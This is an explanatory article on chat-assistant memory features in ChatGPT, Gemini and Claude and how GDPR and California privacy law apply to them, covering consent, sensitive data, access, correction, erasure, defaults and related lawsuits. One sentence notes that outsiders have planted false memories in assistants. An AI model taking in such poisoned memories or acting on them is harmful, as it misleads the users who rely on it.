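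### How the companies replied

OpenAI and Google have mostly responded to such concerns by pointing to their controls. OpenAI tells users they can turn off memory at any time, ask ChatGPT what it remembers, tell it to change something, or use a temporary chat. When Google was preparing to turn on Gemini's automatic memory, spokesperson Elijah Lawal said that learning a user's preferences was key to building a personal assistant and that "easy controls" were equally crucial, according to techyes' *Google gemini ai automatic memory privacy update*.

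Users who know that memory is on can use these controls to stop the assistant from remembering. The controls are less useful to someone who, like Snyder, thinks they have already declined memory. A write notice addresses this problem better, but OpenAI's notices covered only saved memories.

### Lawsuits that mention memory

Plaintiffs in two California lawsuits allege that memory is one of the features that made ChatGPT dangerous. Matthew and Maria Raine filed one of the lawsuits on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), they allege that OpenAI designed several features to make users psychologically dependent, including a memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details".

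Rita Chesterton, a 49-year-old from Pennsylvania, sued OpenAI and Microsoft on March 5, 2026, alleging that prolonged use of ChatGPT caused her severe psychiatric problems, including a psychotic break. In her complaint, she criticizes ChatGPT's April 2025 memory feature for building detailed profiles of users by default (Redmond, 2026, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*). She is seeking damages and an order for stronger protections and warnings. OpenAI didn't respond to Redmond's request for comment. It has generally disputed allegations in such lawsuits and says it continues to improve its safeguards.

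The two lawsuits are mainly about product safety rather than privacy. A "Memory updated" notice wouldn't do much about the harm they allege, because a user can know what an assistant remembers and still become dependent on it. The lawsuits could still affect how companies design memory if a court ordered OpenAI to warn users about the feature or change its default setting. No court seems to have ruled on the memory allegations.

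California courts are coordinating product liability claims over ChatGPT in a proceeding called JCCP 5431. Paul Hebert, who filed a related case, alleges among other things that OpenAI delayed a data access request for more than four months, according to Tech Observer. This allegation matters for user control because an access request is the main legal way to find out what data a settings page doesn't show.

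### Privacy cases about other subjects

Other well-known privacy cases against OpenAI concern different uses of personal data. In 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority about false information in ChatGPT's answers, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. The outcome is unclear.

Two proposed class actions in the US are at an early stage. One, filed in September 2026, concerns outside contractors who review conversations (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). The other, filed in October, concerns training models on children's chats (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*). In another US case, about disclosing information to third parties, OpenAI asked the judge in August to dismiss the claims (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026).

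No one seems to have made a public GDPR complaint about assistant memory itself, and no data protection authority seems to have announced an action over it. People may have complained privately, since authorities don't publish every complaint they receive. Users are also unlikely to complain about a line in a profile they have never seen, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that they are satisfied.

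The total number of privacy complaints wouldn't settle this either. Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 45% more contacts in 2025 than in 2024, and the number was higher still in early 2026. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026), a similar rise across Europe is largely due to people using language models to write their complaints.

### Stored memories as personal data

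The GDPR places most of its duties on the "controller", the organization that decides why and how to use personal data. For ChatGPT users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, the controller is OpenAI Ireland Limited, according to OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024). Google Ireland Limited provides Gemini in the same countries. The Irish data protection authority would therefore normally lead an EU investigation into either assistant's memory, even if the user complained in Spain or Germany. The UK has its own very similar version of the GDPR.

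The GDPR defines personal data broadly, and the definition includes information the user didn't supply. A memory such as "Manages anxiety with medication and running" is therefore personal data even if the user never wrote that she was anxious.

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an analysis from the law firm ZwillGen, Loomba and Leong (2026) point out that saved memories typically sit in searchable storage, like an ordinary customer database. This makes the law easier to apply to saved memories than to the contents of a trained model. A company can find and correct a wrong birthday in a user's saved memory, but if a model gives the wrong birthday for someone, there may be no single record that its maker can correct.

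### Does the law require a write notice?

When a company collects personal data, the GDPR requires it to explain what it will use the data for, its legal basis, how long it will keep the data and what rights people have. A clear privacy notice can do this for all memory writes. The law doesn't expressly require a message each time an assistant saves something, so saving without one isn't automatically unlawful.

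A write notice alone wouldn't satisfy this duty either. A user who sees "Memory updated" learns that something has changed, but not why the company wants the information or when it will delete it. The user needs both the privacy notice and the write notice to understand what is happening to a particular remark.

Companies must also inform people before using their data for a new purpose. Someone who asked about a rash in 2024 wanted an answer and may not have expected the question to become part of a profile in 2025. A log-in message that explained the change clearly enough could meet this requirement, but it wouldn't inform a user who closed it without reading it.

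The EU's top court ruled in 2025 that this duty falls on the company that collects the data, so companies can't pass it on to contractors. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) mentions the ruling in connection with human review.

### Consent and the opt-out

A company also needs a lawful basis for storing personal data. For memory, the realistic options are the user's consent, a contract with her, or the company's "legitimate interests", which it has to weigh against her interests and rights.

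A contract is probably the weakest of these legal bases. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can rely on a contract only for processing that is objectively indispensable to that contract, and doubted that personalized content met this test. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all work with memory turned off, so their developers would struggle to argue that memory is indispensable.

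In its October 2026 privacy pages, Google lists "Memory" among the Gemini features that rely on consent in the EU and UK. But it also cites legitimate interests for using past conversations to give more relevant answers. It doesn't explain which uses of past conversations fall under which legal basis.

Consent requires a clear action by the user. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice ruled that a box ticked in advance isn't valid consent, so leaving a memory setting on when it was already on by default isn't consent either. Gemini's memory is on by default in Germany, according to heise online's *Google expands Gemini in Germany with personalization features*, and in the UK, according to PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users* (2026).

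There may be an innocent explanation, such as Google asking for consent on a separate screen or using "Memory" in a narrower sense than reporters do. If Google relies on legitimate interests instead of consent, an opt-out could be lawful, provided those interests outweigh the user's. The user would then have a right to object, and Google would have to stop unless it had compelling reasons to continue.

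OpenAI's approach in 2025 fits consent better. Free users in Europe saw a prompt before ChatGPT began drawing on their past chats, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025). The prompt gave users a chance to refuse, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI relies on consent as its legal basis.

### Stricter conditions for sensitive information

The GDPR prohibits processing special-category data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Legitimate interests and ordinary contracts aren't on the list, so the most plausible exception for a chat assistant's memory is explicit consent. The audits of exported data found sensitive entries among ChatGPT's saved memories, so the problem can arise in practice.

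In 2022, the Court of Justice held that information can fall into a special category if it indirectly reveals something sensitive. A memory entry such as "Fasting for Ramadan, avoid lunch meetings" would almost certainly qualify, even in a list of scheduling preferences. "Vegetarian" usually would not, but it might if other entries showed that the reason was religious.

A notice that the assistant has saved a memory comes too late to obtain explicit consent, and the user's silence afterwards doesn't count as agreement. Asking before saving could work if the assistant said what it would store and why, and if the user could refuse without losing the answer to her question. The law gives companies a strong reason to ask before saving sensitive memories, even if asking about every memory would be tiresome.

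Claude's setting for sensitive topics comes fairly close to meeting the GDPR's requirements for consent, since it is off until the user turns it on. But a single switch covers subjects as different as health and politics, and consent has to be specific. A regulator might want separate choices, so that a user could let Claude remember her gluten allergy but not how she votes.

Explicit consent is harder to get for inferences. If an assistant combines a user's questions about sleep, running and sertraline into a memory about anxiety, she can't have explicitly agreed to that memory before she knew about it. The company could either ask her to approve the inference or design the system not to make such inferences.

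### Access when the summary is incomplete

Under the GDPR, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The company normally has one month to respond, and can take up to two more if a request is complex. The four months that Hebert alleges would exceed this limit, but his case is in California and the GDPR may not apply to it.

A partial summary on a settings page doesn't by itself violate the GDPR right of access. It becomes a problem if the company treats it as a complete answer to an access request. OpenAI says its summary can leave out details that are "unsuitable for the summary", but the GDPR has no exception on that ground. A company can withhold some information to protect other people's rights or its trade secrets, though those reasons would rarely cover a line about the user's own medication.

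A standard data export may not fully answer an access request either. Zaman and Hoque reported that ChatGPT's export no longer seems to include memory entries. Anyone covered by the GDPR could write to OpenAI and ask specifically for their saved memories, their profile and any conclusions the system has stored about them. The response could help show how OpenAI interprets the right of access.

People whom users mention have rights too. If someone tells an assistant that her sister is pregnant, the sister could ask the company whether it stores this. But the company may have no practical way to find her in millions of users' memories, and she will probably never know that the assistant was told.

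### Correcting a guess

Companies have to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. This duty gives some support to background updating, since an assistant that still lists a user as being in Singapore months after her trip has an outdated record. The duty also applies if the assistant records that she took the trip when she had cancelled it.

Loomba and Leong give the example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. An overeager assistant might infer that the user is no longer allergic. She has a right to have this error corrected, but she must first find it. A write notice showing the full text of the entry would probably alert her, but a summary that left the entry out would not.

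*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends that stored information be up to date and free of contradictions, especially if a system uses it to draw conclusions about people. The guidance is for organizations that use AI agents and doesn't cover home use, but it shows how one European regulator applies the GDPR to the same kind of memory that consumer assistants use.

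Google lets users request a correction through its Help Centre or "Report legal issue" below an answer. Eligible users can also edit their memory summary. Users who can't see the summary may not know which inference to challenge, so they might need to make an access request first.

The correction should also last. If an assistant later recreates the wrong memory from an old chat, the company has arguably not corrected it. A history of changes would help a user notice this and prove it in a complaint. Outsiders have also planted false memories in chat assistants, so visible memory writes help users catch tampering as well as the assistant's own mistakes.

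### Erasure and "Don't mention this again"

A user can require a company to erase her data in several situations, such as when she withdraws the consent the company relied on or when it no longer needs the data. The right covers conclusions drawn about her as well as her own words, though it has exceptions.

"Don't mention this again" leaves the information in place, so it wouldn't satisfy a request for erasure. The AEPD similarly distinguishes turning off storage from telling a system to ignore what it has stored.

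An opt-out may also leave existing data in place, as pausing Claude's memory does. If consent was the only basis for storing an entry and the user withdraws that consent, the company generally has to delete the entry as well as stop using it. Companies therefore need to make clear whether turning off a setting is a pause or a withdrawal of consent.

A user covered by the GDPR can ask OpenAI to erase what it stores about her use of sertraline instead of searching for every mention herself. OpenAI must handle the request without undue delay, though she may still have to say where she mentioned the drug.

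The AEPD calls copies in system logs "shadow memory" and warns that they can build up personal information even when the main memory is well managed. It says companies should design memory and logs so that people can exercise their rights over both.

### Is memory on by default compatible with data protection by default?

By default, companies may process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose, and may keep it only as long as that purpose requires. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, advises organizations to avoid a "default memory" of unnecessary data, set strict retention periods, and let users turn off persistent memory where appropriate.

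Whether consumer assistants meet this standard depends on how broadly a company can define its purpose. If the purpose is to answer today's question about leftover rice, the assistant doesn't need to keep the user's diet for next month. If it is to provide a personal assistant that knows her preferences, as Lawal described Gemini, some memory is necessary. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer the broader purpose. But they offer the same assistants with memory off, which suggests that many people use them without needing it.

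No regulator seems to have settled this question for chat assistants. Even on the broader description, an assistant probably doesn't need to keep every passing remark indefinitely. An expiry date for minor details would protect users who never open the settings, which neither a write notice nor a review panel can do.

The AEPD also recommends keeping memory for different purposes separate. ChatGPT's project-only memory does this for users who set it up, but protection by default would mean separating health conversations from job applications, for example, unless the user chose to combine them.

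### Why Europe got memory later

The companies don't seem to have published a legal reason for the delays in Europe, though many people assume that the GDPR caused them. When OpenAI left Europe and South Korea out of its 2024 expansion, Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT Plus expands memory feature, excludes Europe and Korea* (2024) described privacy law only as the likely reason. In the forum thread about Europe's exclusion in 2025, an administrator confirmed that the feature wasn't available in the EU and Switzerland but didn't explain why.

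A post in another thread, *EU limited ChatGPT to Google Searc*, includes ChatGPT's reply to a user who complained that it could no longer remember her. According to the reply, memory was unavailable in Sweden because of the GDPR. This isn't evidence of OpenAI's reasons, since a model can easily repeat a common assumption about its maker.

The GDPR is still a plausible explanation. But if OpenAI and Google were both responding to privacy law, they interpreted it differently, since OpenAI left chat-history memory off by default in Europe and Google turned Gemini's on.

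### How US law differs

The US has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so a user's rights depend largely on where she lives. California's consumer privacy law gives residents a right to correct inaccurate information. Loomba and Leong note that it also treats inferences used to build a profile of someone as personal information. A Californian could therefore challenge the line about anxiety even if she never told the assistant she was anxious.

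A user's right to have a company delete an inference about her is less certain. California's deletion right covers information that a business collected from the consumer, which may not include a conclusion the business drew itself. She might be able to make the company correct a wrong inference but not delete an accurate one.

California also relies more on opting out. Companies generally don't need permission to store sensitive information, although users can limit some uses of it. Individuals can sue under the privacy law only over certain data breaches, and the state enforces the rest. A user who wanted to sue over an unannounced memory write would probably have to rely on a different law, such as one against misleading business practices.

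In the case about third-party disclosure, OpenAI argues that the plaintiff can't sue because she "consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy". It might make the same argument about memory. If a US court accepted it, a company could defend a silent memory update by pointing to a document the user had accepted years earlier. The argument would be much weaker in the EU, where a request for consent has to be clearly separate from other terms.
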